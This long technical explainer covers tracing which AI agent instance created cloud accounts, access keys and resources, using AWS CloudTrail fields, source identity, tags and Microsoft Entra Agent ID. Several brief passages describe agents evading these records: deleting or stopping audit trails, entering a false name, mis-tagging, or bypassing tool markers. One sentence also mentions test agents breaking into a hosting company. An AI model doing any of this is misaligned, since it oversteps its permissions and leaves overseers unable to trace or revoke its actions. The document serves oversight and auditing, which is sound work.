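# Tracing which AI agent created which accounts, keys and cloud resources

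## What tracing a created resource requires

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by repeatedly planning a step, carrying it out with software tools and observing the result. While doing this, the agent may open a user account, generate an access key, start a server or set up a code repository, and each of these can outlast the task, sometimes by years. Attribution means establishing which agent created such a resource and on whose behalf. The agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for, and its operator is the organization that runs it and holds its internal records.

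Agents can now create accounts and obtain keys and cloud resources with little human help. Cloudflare (2026), a company that hosts websites and applications, announced on 30 April that coding agents could open an account with it, start a paid subscription, register a domain and receive a token for deploying code. A person must accept the terms of service, and the agent may stop to ask for approval, but no other human step is needed. The next day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and its partners in four other countries published guidance on agents, and their notice listed accountability gaps among the new risks. About ten weeks later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

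### How a service identifies a caller

When a program asks a cloud provider for a storage bucket (a container for files), it sends a credential, which is either a secret or proof that the sender holds one. The provider's software checks the credential, looks up the identity it belongs to, checks whether that identity may create buckets, and creates the bucket. It then writes an entry in the audit log, the service's record of which identity did what and when. The software never checks who or what composed the request. If a worker pastes her key into an agent's settings, her requests and the agent's arrive with the same credential and appear under the same name in the log.

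When an agent uses a worker's credential, a patient investigator can sometimes tell the agent's actions from the worker's by the network address and client software that many logs record. These are hints at best, because the agent may run on the worker's own laptop and client programs report their own names. Still, *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) goes a little too far in concluding that an action an agent takes with a person's credential looks like that person's own in every later log.

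Credentials differ mainly in how long they last. A long-lived key works for anyone who holds it until someone revokes it, so a copy left in a script can still work months later. A temporary credential expires automatically, usually within hours, and a program must request each new one from an issuer, which can therefore record every grant. An account is a lasting record under which a service keeps a customer's settings, permissions and often bills. Companies also set up accounts for programs, known as service accounts. A cloud resource is anything a cloud provider stores or runs for a customer, such as a bucket, a database or a server. A cloud user is both a resource and an identity, because somebody creates it and it can then hold keys and create other resources.

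### Dana's weekly report

Suppose Dana works for a company that runs its own agents, and she asks one of them to publish a weekly sales report. The agent writes a script to do this. It creates a storage bucket for the report, and a cloud user with an access key so the script can upload files. It adds a deploy key, which gives a machine access to a single code repository, so the script can fetch its own latest version. Finally, it opens an account at an email-sending service to send the report to its readers. The job takes twenty minutes, and then the agent instance, this one running copy of the agent, shuts down. The script continues to send the report every Monday.

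The agent used a temporary credential from the company for the cloud work, Dana's own access token at the code host, and a company address to sign up for the email service. The records of those twenty minutes are now in four places.

| Item | Who holds the record | What the record is likely to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Storage bucket | Cloud provider, in the company's audit log | The cloud identity behind the temporary credential |
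| Cloud user and its access key | Cloud provider, in the same log | The same cloud identity, and an identifier for the new key |
| Deploy key | Code host | Dana's name, or her token |
| Email-sending account | Email service | The sign-up address, the payer, a network address |
| The agent's run | Dana's employer, as operator | Dana's request and the agent's steps, if the company kept them |

Her employer's administrators can read the cloud log at any time and can probably get the code host's records. The email service has no obligation to give them a log, and nobody at the company will know to ask for one unless somebody remembers that the account exists.

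### The four links

Months later, a security scanner flags the bucket because anyone on the internet can read it. To trace the bucket back to Dana, an investigator has to establish four links, and different organizations hold the evidence for them.

Tracing starts with the creation event, the log entry that the cloud provider wrote when the bucket was created. The link from a resource to its creation event is usually the easiest to establish, but it can be lost as log entries expire. *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) examined a company whose cloud audit log covered only the last 90 days. Tracing anything older requires a saved copy of the log from that time.

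The investigator then has to link the creation event to a credential. The same entry normally contains an identifier for the credential or the cloud identity it represents, but that identity is often an intermediate one. Gilat and colleagues point out that the creator in such records is frequently a deployment pipeline (automation that installs software) or a role session, in which a person or program temporarily takes on a set of permissions. To learn who asked for that session, the investigator needs the issuer's records. The issuer may be the cloud provider or the company's own login system.

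Tracing the credential to an agent instance is harder, and outside services can seldom help. The operator decided which running copy received which credential, so the operator must have recorded it. If forty copies work through one service account, their log entries look alike. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) therefore ask for identifiers that distinguish running copies, since copies share the name of the agent or model, in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government. The record must also outlast the copy. According to a commentary in SC Media, an agent may terminate long before anyone notices a problem, and by then the operator should have saved the following: who created the agent, which permissions it had or inherited, which systems it entered, what it did there, whether it started other agents, and when it ended.

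The last link, from the agent instance to its principal, also depends on the operator's records. Reid and colleagues describe three ways to lose it. The agent may act through an account that several people share, it may serve many people without anyone logging which task belonged to whom, or the company may never have tied its agents' identities to responsible owners. Subagents add another step. If Dana's agent had handed the email sign-up to a subagent, the investigator would have to follow the delegation chain, the path by which authority passed from Dana to the agent and then to the subagent.

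Tracing fails if any one of the four links breaks. If each link held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold about 66% of the time.

When the logs don't identify who is responsible for a resource, an investigator can sometimes find a person through other records. A tag on a storage bucket may lead to a deployment, then to a code repository, and then to a current employee who recently changed the code. Gilat and colleagues at Sola Security built a system of language-model agents that follows such routes, and tested it on 100 resources in one organization's Amazon cloud. For 99 of them, the system proposed at least one owner whom the records confirmed. A general-purpose coding agent with access to the live platforms, but no prior knowledge of the organization, did so for 89. Of the people the system found, 65 percent were supported by work tickets, 46 percent by code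 history, and only 18 percent by activity in the cloud audit log.

The result is encouraging for finding someone to fix a bucket, but the test covered one small organization, with a directory of 73 people, and the organization could access every source. Finding owners is also different from attribution. The study never counts software identities as owners, so its answer is a list of people who built, run or depend on the resource, which need not identify the agent instance that created it.

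### How many organizations can tell agents from people

The figure most often cited for this problem is from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Its press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), puts the share of such organizations at 68 percent. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that the survey collected 228 responses from IT and security professionals online in January 2026.

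According to Baron, 32 percent of organizations could "very clearly distinguish between actions performed by AI agents and humans". The headline figure of 68 percent covers all the rest, including anyone who gave a middling answer, but the headline leaves out the word "very". On a related item, 69 percent of all respondents agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator, 25 percent strongly and 44 percent somewhat. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37 percent claimed they could trace an agent's actions but could not very clearly tell them from a person's. Either many of them have records that they could piece together with effort, or "somewhat agree" overstates what respondents can do.

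Aembit, which sells identity and access management for agents, commissioned the survey and helped write the questionnaire, so the headline result should be treated with caution. The answers about actual set-ups are more concrete and fit the pattern. When agents act, 43 percent of respondents said they appear under a shared or generic service account, and 31 percent said they appear under a human user's identity. Only 36 percent gave agents a dedicated identity, and 52 percent used an application or workload identity. Many organizations evidently use several of these methods. In Strata Identity's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026), a separate survey for another identity vendor, only 28 percent could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments, which is a stricter test than the one Baron's 69 percent passed.

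Neither result applies directly to Dana's bucket. Being able to tell an agent from a human doesn't mean being able to tell one copy of an agent from another. Both surveys also cover what agents do, with no separate question about what they leave behind.

### What attribution is for

Clean-up is the everyday reason to trace a resource to its creator. People are reluctant to delete a storage bucket that a report may still depend on, so unclaimed resources pile up, and some become dangerous. Gilat and colleagues cite a count of more than 20,000 cloud resources that attackers had taken over after organizations gave them up but kept referring to them. They also cite a vendor's survey of 300 professionals in which about half spent at least as much time coordinating fixes, including finding owners, as analyzing the risks.

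Revocation is more urgent. When an agent misbehaves, Baron's respondents most often disable its identity or revoke its session tokens (49 percent each), or shut down the computing environment where it runs (42 percent). None of these would be enough in Dana's case. The new cloud user has its own access key, the deploy key belongs to the repository, and the email account has its own login, so all of them would keep working after the agent was stopped. To revoke all of an agent's access, a company needs a list of everything the agent created.

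Reid and colleagues note that an agent cannot answer for the damage it causes, since no one can sanction it. Organizations disagree about who should. When an agent does something unintended, 28 percent of Baron's respondents assign responsibility to security or IT teams, 25 percent to developers, and 6 percent to the person who started the task, while 15 percent are unsure. A company may reasonably decide that Dana is not to blame for a public bucket, but it has to know that the bucket came from her task before it can decide.

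Services have worked out tracing best for billing, because they want to be paid. In Cloudflare's arrangement, the payments company Stripe vouches for the user's identity and supplies a payment token, with a default limit of $100 a month for each provider. Cloudflare then knows whose account it is and whom to charge. Billing hardly requires an identifier for the agent instance that placed the order, and Cloudflare's announcement doesn't describe one.

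### Two readings of the problem

On one view, tracing agents poses few new problems. Companies have long run programs under service accounts, let several programs share one account, and forgotten who set it up. The usual remedies are a separate identity for each program, temporary credentials in place of long-lived keys, a named owner, and durable logs. Another commentary in SC Media holds that the tools already exist but companies have not configured them. OAuth, a standard for granting programs limited access to a service, has had a suitable mechanism in production for over a decade. Reid and colleagues agree that, within a single organization, mature standards can prevent all three ways of losing the principal. The joint government guidance, as GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* summarizes it, also recommends a distinct identity for each agent, with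 its own keys and certificates. Even the Cloud Security Alliance, which urges companies to stop treating agents as extensions of users or service accounts, prescribes clear identities, narrow access and continuous visibility, which a good administrator would also want for a service account.

The other view is that these methods miss two features of agents. Agents run as many short-lived copies, so an identity for "the reporting agent" may cover thousands of separate runs. They also choose their tools at run time. Cloudflare describes an agent that picks services from a catalog without its user needing to know what the catalog offers. A user who never chose an email service is less likely to remember it later.

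Resources that agents create can create more resources. Zhu and Wang (2026) observe in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that one successful call may return a credential, an account, a computing environment or a new remote agent. The same permitted request can produce a server with a narrow read-only role or one with much broader permissions, and the record may be identical in both cases. They propose quarantining each new resource until software has established what the resource can do. In Dana's case, if someone copies the new access key and uses it to make a second bucket, that bucket's creation event leads to the cloud user, and the investigator must start over and trace that user.

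A defender of the first view could fairly reply that ordinary deployment scripts have long created users and keys too. The difference, if there is one, is what was written down beforehand. Someone wrote the script and usually someone else reviewed it, so an investigator can trace the pipeline to a commit and the commit to its author. Dana asked for a weekly report, but the decision to create a cloud user appears only in the agent's transcript, which her employer may not have kept. A fair test of the first view is therefore a company that has followed all its recommendations. If investigators there still lose the trail at the email service, or one step past the access key, then better internal practices will not be enough.

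## Audit logs and resource tags in an AWS account

Suppose Dana's employer hosts its cloud resources on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and has followed the standard advice. Its agents use temporary credentials, each type of agent has its own cloud identity, and administrators can read the audit log, which AWS calls CloudTrail. If the company has also configured the log well, an investigator can trace the public bucket to Dana with a single search. The access key that the agent left behind is harder to trace. Log entries for later calls with that key contain no reference to the agent or to Dana, so the investigator has to find both in older entries.

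### Finding the creation event

CloudTrail starts recording as soon as a customer opens an account. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes the free part, called the event history, as a searchable record of the past 90 days that customers cannot alter. It covers management events, such as creating or deleting a resource, but not data events, such as writing a file to a bucket. The event history therefore includes the creation of Dana's bucket but not the script's weekly uploads.

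Each search covers one account and one Region (a geographic group of data centers) and accepts one filter besides the date range. AWS normally records the creation of users and access keys in its Northern Virginia Region, so an investigator who searches only the bucket's Region may miss the key.

If the agent ran on 2 March 2026 and the scanner flagged the bucket on 3 August, the event history reaches back only to 5 May and no longer includes the creation event. To keep entries longer, the company must already have set up a trail, which copies new entries to a storage bucket, where they stay until somebody deletes them. AWS's documentation also recommends a searchable store called CloudTrail Lake, but it has been closed to new customers since 31 May 2026, according to AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change*. AWS refers them to CloudWatch, its monitoring service.

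An agent with broad permissions could stop the trail or delete its files. Changes to a trail do not affect the event history, so that record would survive, but it only covers the last 90 days. A company can reduce this risk by sending the trail's files to a separate account that its agents cannot reach.

### The identity fields in a log entry

With a trail in place, the entry for Dana's bucket might look like this example, which uses invented names and keys and omits most fields.

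```
eventTime         2026-03-02T09:04:11Z
eventName         CreateBucket
userIdentity
  type            AssumedRole
  arn             arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/report-agent/run-4471
  accessKeyId     ASIAEXAMPLERUN4471
  sessionContext
    sessionIssuer   report-agent
    sourceIdentity  dana
requestParameters
  bucketName      weekly-sales-report
```

AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* defines the fields of the `userIdentity` block, which describes the credential used to make the call. The `type` field is `IAMUser` when the caller uses the key of a user in Identity and Access Management (IAM), the AWS system for identities and permissions. It is `AssumedRole` when the caller uses temporary credentials from a role. Other values cover the account's root user, AWS services and callers from other accounts, but none identifies the caller as an agent.

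The `arn`, or Amazon Resource Name, identifies the caller and here contains the account number, the role `report-agent` and the session name `run-4471`. The `accessKeyId` is the public part of the credential, which AWS can log without exposing the secret. In AWS's examples, the IDs of temporary keys usually begin with ASIA and those of long-lived keys with AKIA. The `sessionContext` block appears only for temporary credentials and gives the role and when AWS issued the credentials.

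Whoever starts a session chooses its name. Dana's employer uses the run number, which links the log entry to one agent instance. A company that reuses the same name loses this link. This mistake is easy to make, as sample code in an AWS security blog post about agents uses the fixed session name `agent-data-reader`. In the log, copies of an agent that ran this code would differ only in their temporary key IDs, which the operator would have to match against its own records.

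### Roles and the source identity

A program takes on a role's permissions by calling the AssumeRole operation with the credential it already has. AWS checks the role's trust policy, which lists who may assume the role, and returns a temporary credential. In Dana's case, the company's agent platform did this under its own identity, then passed the resulting `report-agent` credential to the agent.

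From then on, the log entries omit the original caller's identity by default. For calls that follow an AssumeRole request, a table in AWS's *Logging IAM and Amazon STS API calls with Amazon CloudTrail* lists "Role identity only (no user)". To find the user, an investigator must look up the log entry for the AssumeRole request.

A program can also use its session in one role to assume a second role, which AWS calls role chaining. The second session has its own session name and temporary key. Each further role adds another AssumeRole entry that the investigator has to find, possibly in another account.

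AWS (2021) introduced the source identity to save investigators this work. When a program assumes the first role, it can supply a short text, such as a user name, which CloudTrail then includes with most of the session's later calls. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, the value persists when the program assumes another role, and nobody can change it during the session because AWS refuses any role request that supplies a different value. In one of AWS's sample entries, a user called John is using `JohnRole1` to assume `JohnRole2`. The caller's ARN contains only the first role and its session name, but the source identity is still `John`.

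Administrators must grant permission for the source identity at every step. When the chain crosses into another account, both the calling identity's permissions and the target role's trust policy must allow it. Otherwise the request fails with an access-denied error, according to another AWS blog post. This helps attribution because an incomplete set-up stops the work instead of silently dropping the name. But if the first program never sets a source identity and no policy requires one, everything runs normally and the field is missing from the log.

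AWS does not check whether the source identity is true. An agent that could assume the role itself and supply any text might enter a colleague's name instead of Dana's. The platform should set the value before the agent starts, and the trust policy should restrict who may set it and which values they may use. An example policy from AWS lets a user called DevUser assume a role only if the source identity is his user name.

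The value can be up to 64 characters long and may include a plus sign and hyphens. The company could use `dana+run-4471`, which would put both the principal and the agent instance in every log entry, even after the agent switched roles several times. The session name alone can't do this, because each new role starts a session with a new name.

### Where the access key breaks the chain

Two minutes after creating the bucket, Dana's agent creates a cloud user called `report-uploader`, and then a key for it. The entry for the key still contains her name:

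```
eventTime         2026-03-02T09:06:40Z
eventName         CreateAccessKey
userIdentity
  type            AssumedRole
  arn             arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/report-agent/run-4471
  accessKeyId     ASIAEXAMPLERUN4471
  sessionContext
    sourceIdentity  dana
responseElements
  userName        report-uploader
  accessKeyId     AKIAEXAMPLEUPLOAD
```

In June, somebody or something uses the new key to create a second bucket:

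```
eventTime         2026-06-15T14:22:03Z
eventName         CreateBucket
userIdentity
  type            IAMUser
  arn             arn:aws:iam::111122223333:user/report-uploader
  accessKeyId     AKIAEXAMPLEUPLOAD
requestParameters
  bucketName      sales-archive
```

The June entry has no role, session name or source identity, although nobody misconfigured anything. AWS attaches the source identity to a role session, and a call made directly with a long-lived key is not part of one. If the script used its key to assume a role, it would start a new chain, whose most natural source identity would be `report-uploader`.

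Banning long-lived keys would help, but the log entries for the script's actions still wouldn't include Dana's name. Suppose the agent had installed the script in Lambda, the AWS service for running small programs on demand, and given it a role. AWS would issue temporary credentials for each run, and a field called `inScopeOf` could identify the function that received them. The function would not inherit the source identity from the agent's session, which ended in March, so the investigator would still have to find the event that created the function, but this is better than a key that anyone with a copy can use.

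### Tracing a key back to its creator

The March entry contains the ID of the new key in its `responseElements`, the part of an entry that records what AWS sent back. CloudTrail keeps the full response for calls that change something. It also keeps the response to AssumeRole, without the secret key, even though it classes that call as read-only. An investigator can therefore connect each credential to the event that issued it:

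1. Take the access key ID from the call under investigation.
2. Find the earlier event whose response contains that ID. For a long-lived key, this is a CreateAccessKey event. For a temporary one, it is usually AssumeRole or a related call.
3. Read who made the earlier call, including the session name and source identity.
4. If the caller is a person, or an agent session that the operator can identify, stop. Otherwise, take the key ID from the earlier call and return to step 2.

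The second bucket needs only one lookup. The June entry contains `AKIAEXAMPLEUPLOAD`, and the 2 March event that created this key lists run 4471 as the caller, with the source identity `dana`. If the script had used its key to create another user, and that user had created the bucket, the search would take two lookups. The search can't loop, because AWS has to issue a credential before anyone can use it, so each lookup leads to an earlier event.

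A trace should start from the access key rather than the user name, because AWS lets a user hold two access keys at once, and different identities may have created them. If an administrator had set up `report-uploader` a year earlier and the agent had only added a second key, the user's creation event would identify the administrator.

The same method works forward in time. The investigator starts with the agent's session, lists every credential that its calls created, then lists what each of those credentials created, and continues until nothing new turns up. This gives Dana's employer the list it needs for revocation, at least within the account. An AWS guide to incident response includes the first step of such a search. In its scenario, an attacker steals temporary credentials from a web server and tries to create a user called `adm1n`, but the request fails because the server's role lacks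 permission. The guide's next step is to search the same session for other attempts to create users, roles or keys. The session name was the server's ID, which led the investigators to the compromised machine.

#### When the search fails

Tracing is most likely to fail because log entries are missing. On 3 August the event history still contains the June event, but the March event has expired. Without a trail, the investigator can see that `report-uploader` created the second bucket but not who created `report-uploader`. IAM still shows each existing key's creation date, so the operator could check which agents were running that day. This might narrow the answer to a few runs.

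AWS warns that the key ID, `accessKeyId`, can also be absent or blank for security reasons, and it is blank in several AWS examples. The investigator can then use the user name and the date to look for the key, though two keys may still match.

A search can also find every entry and still not identify the agent instance. If all agents share a role and a session name, and nobody set a source identity, the last AssumeRole entry leads only to the company's agent platform, and identifying the instance depends on the platform's records. AWS's blog post about agents says that AgentCore, its service for hosting agents, by default applies the execution role chosen by the customer to everything the agent does. Customers who want separate credentials for each task have to write code that requests them.

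A successful search can point to the wrong culprit because it finds who created a key, not who used it. If an intruder copied the key from the script in June, the search would still lead to run 4471 and to Dana, although neither was involved with the second bucket. The investigator should compare the network address and client software in the June entry with those of the weekly uploads. This comparison is possible only if the company had already turned on logging of data events.

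### Calls that involve other accounts and companies

Many companies divide their resources among several AWS accounts, and some let a vendor's software work in them. When an identity in one account assumes a role in another, CloudTrail writes an entry in both accounts. In AWS's example, John, a user in account 777788889999, assumes a role in account 111122223333. The entry in John's account contains his user name and full ARN, but the entry in the other account contains only his account number and an internal ID.

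The two entries have the same `sharedEventID`. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* defines this as an identifier for a single action that CloudTrail reports to more than one account. Each entry also has its own `eventID` and the number of the account that received it. The administrator of the receiving account can give the shared ID to the other account's administrator and ask who made the call. An administrator can then use the temporary key ID in the entry to find everything the caller did with the role, as AWS explains in a blog post on auditing such calls.

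The other account's owner must have kept the entry and be willing to search for it. But if John set a source identity, both entries contain it, and the receiving administrator may not need to ask. She would have to trust that the other company set it truthfully, unless her own trust policy restricted the permitted values.

AWS services differ in how much they log for the other account when a request crosses accounts. According to AWS's *Cross-account CloudTrail logging*, Lake Formation, which manages access to large collections of data, logs cross-account access for both accounts but leaves out the caller's ARN unless the caller's account opts in. CloudTrail also omits some details of refused requests. According to AWS's *Receiving CloudTrail log files from multiple accounts*, when a caller's own account lacks permission to reach another company's bucket, CloudTrail removes the bucket owner's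 account number from the caller's copy of the data event. A refused attempt to assume a role in another account leaves no entry in the target account. These gaps in the records of refused requests rarely matter for tracing a resource, since a refused request creates nothing, but they can hide what else an agent tried.

AWS logs a separate field, `invokedByDelegate`, when a customer gives a product provider temporary access and the provider then acts in the customer's account. In the sample entry in AWS's *CloudTrail* (2025), the call runs under the customer's own `Admin` role, and only this field shows that the provider, account 444455556666, made it. Without the field, the customer might well blame its own administrator. The field gives only the provider's account number, so if the provider runs many agents, only the provider's records can show which one acted.

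Another field, `onBehalfOf`, can identify a person behind a call. It contains a user ID from IAM Identity Center, the AWS service through which employees sign in, and identifies the directory that holds the user's record. AWS's *Monitoring and auditing with CloudTrail* (2026) describes its use in SageMaker, a machine-learning service, where entries would otherwise contain only the role. AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* adds that in an identity-enhanced session, CloudTrail logs the user's ID with all the role's actions. This ID is stronger evidence than a source identity, which is free text, because it comes from the sign-in system. The ID is a long string of letters and digits, so to match it to a name later, the company has to keep the directory records of people who leave.

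If Dana's agent worked in such a session, `onBehalfOf` would identify Dana and the role would identify the type of agent. The log would omit any subagents in between, because AWS documents no field for a full delegation chain like the one some OAuth tokens can carry. The shared event ID works only between AWS accounts, so the email service in Dana's case never receives one.

### Telling an agent's calls from a person's

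According to AWS's blog post about agents, an agent on a developer's laptop often runs on the developer's administrator credentials or a shared role. A source identity of `dana` then doesn't show whether Dana or the agent made a call.

AWS runs several servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. When an agent's call passes through one of them, the server adds one marker showing that the call came through an AWS-run MCP server and another containing the server's name, according to a separate AWS post. Administrators can write rules that use these markers, for example to let an agent read buckets but not delete them. In *CloudTrail*, a workshop exercise on an AWS staff site, participants look for the second marker in log entries to separate their agent's calls from their own.

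The server's log entries may be more useful for attribution than the markers. According to AWS's logging guide for its main MCP server, the entry for a tool call contains a copy of the agent's request and an MCP session ID. An operator that records the same session ID can connect the call to an agent instance. However, the guide's sample entry is a data event, so it would not appear in CloudTrail's free event history. When the agent signs in through OAuth, CloudTrail also logs IDs for the client program and the sign-in session.

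A marker is good evidence that a call came through an agent's tools, because AWS adds it on its own servers and callers cannot fake it. But agents can easily avoid markers, so a missing one does little to show that a person made the call. An agent that can run shell commands can call AWS directly, which leaves a log entry with no marker. A company that runs its own MCP server gets no automatic markers either. It has to attach session tags (labels on a role session) when the server assumes a role, and trust that nobody has modified the server's code.

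The script's calls with Dana's access key would also lack markers, because the script sends them straight to AWS. The CreateAccessKey call would have a marker if the agent had created the key through AWS's server.

### The AWS FinOps Agent

The AWS FinOps Agent, which AWS has released as a preview, answers questions about cloud spending. Its documentation is a useful test of how much a cloud provider records when it builds the agent itself. AWS's *Monitoring and observability* divides the log entries into three groups:

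| Action | Cloud identity in the log | User's source identity |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator sets up the agent | The administrator's own | Not needed |
| A user starts a conversation, task or automation in the web application | A role that all web users share | Included |
| The agent calls another AWS service, such as the one for cost data | The agent's role | Included |

The last row matters most because the agent works under its own role, which lets an investigator tell its calls from the user's, while the source identity still shows whose request led to them. If the customer has set up the permissions correctly, every one of these calls should be logged with both the role and the source identity. The guide's closing paragraph is less precise and mentions only the role when it describes how CloudTrail logs the agent's calls, so an administrator would do well to check a few real entries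 before relying on the source identity field.

AWS warns that CloudTrail generally does not capture the source identity when an AWS service acts for a person. The FinOps Agent seems to avoid this by assuming roles in the customer's account and passing the user's identifier to the resulting sessions. Other companies could copy the design, since it uses only roles and a source identity.

The source identity here is an internal ID rather than a name. It begins with AIDA for a cloud user and with AROA for someone who signs in through a role. AWS normally identifies a role session by the role's ID, a colon and the session name, but a source identity cannot contain a colon. If the value holds only the role's ID, it won't distinguish between employees who sign in through the same role. The log shows who created an automation, but the guide doesn't specify whose identifier appears when the automation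 runs weeks later with nobody signed in.

CloudTrail never receives the agent's reasoning, its tool calls or the content of its conversations, which go to a separate journal inside the agent's own system. If the agent looked up the wrong account's costs, CloudTrail could show which user was behind the request and which AWS service the agent called, but only the journal could show what the user asked for or why the agent chose that call. In the stolen-credentials scenario, CloudTrail recorded that the attacker had sent 944 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) to a language model and received 126 back, but not the text itself. The customer could recover the text only if it had already switched on a different log.

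The agent's two example calls only read cost data and log entries. The documentation therefore shows that a log can connect an agent's calls to a user, but not what happens when an agent creates a key and the agent's session ends.

### Resource tags

A resource tag stays with the resource, so it can outlast the log entry that identifies the creator. If the first bucket had a tag reading `created-by: dana`, the investigator in August would not need the March log. Her trust in the tag should depend on who or what wrote it.

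The simplest approach is to instruct the agent to tag everything it creates. The agent may forget, and because it chooses each tag's value, it can enter the wrong one if it is mistaken or manipulated. Anyone with permission to change tags can also overwrite the value later. CloudTrail logs the change, but that entry has the same retention limits as other log entries.

A company can also use an IAM policy to deny requests to create a resource unless they include a `created-by` tag, and another rule can stop agents from changing that tag afterward. Requiring the tag works only where the service accepts tags in the creation request. It also guarantees only that the tag exists, so an agent could satisfy the rule with `created-by: agent`. Administrators can tighten the rule by comparing one part of a request with another, as AWS does in its DevUser example. The policy could require the tag to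 match the session's source identity, so that the agent could not name anyone else.

The company can instead have a program add tags from the log. Shortly after a resource is created, AWS sends the program a copy of the log event, and the program tags the resource with the caller's identity. The agent doesn't choose the value. But the program copies whatever identity the log contains, so the second bucket would get the tag `created-by: report-uploader` unless the program first traced the key back to run 4471. The program also needs separate code for many types of resource, and when it fails, new resources have no tag.

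AWS can generate a tag called `createdBy` from CloudTrail to help customers allocate costs. Its value contains the identity type, an account or key ID, and a user name or session name where available. For Dana's bucket, it should include `run-4471`, which the operator could match to Dana even after the log entry had expired. Nobody can edit or delete the tag, so it is more reliable than one the agent writes.

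The `createdBy` tag has many gaps, which AWS lists in its billing documentation. The owner of the company's main account must activate the tag, and it applies only to resources created after that. AWS adds it in 14 Regions and for a fixed list of resource types, which includes buckets, servers and databases but not cloud users or access keys. AWS does this on a best-effort basis, and unusually large log entries can make it fail. The tag appears only in the billing console and billing reports, where a security investigator might not think to look.

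| How the tag gets there | Dana's bucket | The cloud user | The access key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent adds it | If the agent remembers | If the agent remembers | Not possible |
| A policy requires it | If the service accepts tags at creation | Yes | Not possible |
| A program copies it from the log | Yes | Yes | Not possible |
| AWS adds `createdBy` | After activation, in supported Regions | No | No |

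Access keys break the chain linking a resource to the agent that created it, and AWS does not support tags on them. Tagging the IAM user is a partial substitute, but if the user has two keys, the tag cannot reliably show who created each one.

Azure and Google Cloud have similar systems with similar weaknesses. Azure's policy service can refuse a resource that lacks a required tag, or add the tag itself. Google Cloud calls its simple name-and-value pairs labels, and reserves the word "tag" for values that administrators define in advance and can restrict. On either cloud, requiring a value, or requiring that it come from an approved list, does not prove that the value is correct.

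Tags are also deleted with the resource. CloudTrail can copy tags into its log entries only in CloudTrail Lake, and events about deleted resources have no tags even there. If a resource was created before the company started tagging, a program can tag it as long as its creation event is still in the log, which without a trail covers only the last 90 days. For the rest, a search like that of Gilat and colleagues can find a likely owner to name in the tag, but that owner may not be the creator.

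The company can keep its own register of access keys. Each time CloudTrail reports a CreateAccessKey event, a program can save the key's ID, the session that created it and the source identity for as long as the key exists. The investigator in August could then look up `AKIAEXAMPLEUPLOAD` and find Dana's run without any log entries from March. The register would cover only keys that AWS issued, so it would not include the deploy key that the code host created in the same twenty minutes.

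## Agent identities in Microsoft Entra and Google Cloud

AWS logs can show which role an agent used, but AWS has no identity type reserved for agents. Microsoft and Google have each added one. Their logs can mark actions as an agent's, whatever the agent's name, but only if the company has registered the agent under the new type. In both systems, a single identity can cover many running copies of an agent.

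### How Entra represents an agent

Microsoft Entra ID is a directory service where companies keep their staff accounts and sign-in rules. Each company has its own directory, called a tenant. Software normally appears in the tenant as a service principal, which is roughly a service account. Entra Agent ID adds several kinds of object for agents.

An agent identity is a special service principal that represents one agent, with its own permissions but no password, key or certificate. The credentials belong to the agent identity blueprint, a template for all agents of one kind. In an example from Microsoft, a company has one blueprint for its "Sales Assistant Agent" and separate agent identities for North America, South America and several types of customer. An administrator can disable one of these agents alone, or all of them through the blueprint. The blueprint also has its own service principal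 in the tenant, called the blueprint principal, which creates the agent identities.

Some systems, such as mailboxes and Teams channels, accept only user accounts. An agent that needs to use such a system can have an agent's user account, which Entra pairs with a single agent identity.

Entra also records who is responsible for an agent. The sponsor, a person or group, is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. Microsoft requires at least one sponsor when a company creates a blueprint or an agent identity. The company can also name an owner to handle the technical settings. If a signed-in user creates the agent without specifying a sponsor, Entra normally makes that user the sponsor, so the sponsor may be a developer who has never met the people the agent works for.

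Because an agent identity has no credentials, the platform that hosts the agent has to obtain tokens for it. Microsoft describes how this works in Foundry, its service for building and running agents:

1. The platform proves to Entra that it may act for the blueprint.
2. Entra issues a token for one of the blueprint's agent identities.
3. The platform exchanges this for an access token that works with one service, such as Azure Storage.
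4. The platform sends the access token with the agent's request, and the service checks the agent's permissions.

When an agent works alone, for example on a nightly schedule, its token's subject is the agent identity and no user appears, so the token doesn't identify whom the agent is acting for. When the agent acts for a signed-in user, the token's subject is that user and the agent is listed as the actor.

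### Agents in the Entra logs

The Entra audit log records changes to the directory, such as new users and applications. It has no separate category for agents. Microsoft logs each event under the ordinary type of object involved and adds a property called `agentType`:

| Object | Logged as | `agentType` value |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Application | `agenticApp` |
| Blueprint principal | Service principal | `agentIdentityBlueprintPrincipal` |
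| Agent identity | Service principal | `agenticAppInstance` |
| Agent's user account | User | `agentIDuser` |
| Anything else | Its usual type | `notAgentic` |

The property can appear in three parts of an entry. `initiatedBy` and `performedBy` describe who or what acted, and `targetResources` describes what the action changed. An investigator has to check all three, because when an administrator deletes an agent, the agent appears only in `targetResources`. Another property, `blueprintId`, links an agent identity to its blueprint.

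Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about how easy it is to identify agents in audit logs. Its FAQ says that the logs "don't distinguish agent identities" by default, and that administrators should look up each object's ID in the directory to find out what it is. The guide to agent logs describes `agentType` as part of a changed log format, so the FAQ may be out of date. A company can check by creating a test agent and looking at what its own log contains. Programs that read the log receive two of the values, `agentIdentityBlueprintPrincipal` and `agentIDuser`, only if they send a special request header.

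The sign-in log records when Entra issues tokens, and administrators can filter it with an "Is Agent" option. A third log covers requests to Microsoft Graph, the programming interface for Entra and Microsoft 365. This log lists agents as ordinary applications or users, so an investigator has to match its IDs against the sign-in log.

### An agent that creates a helper

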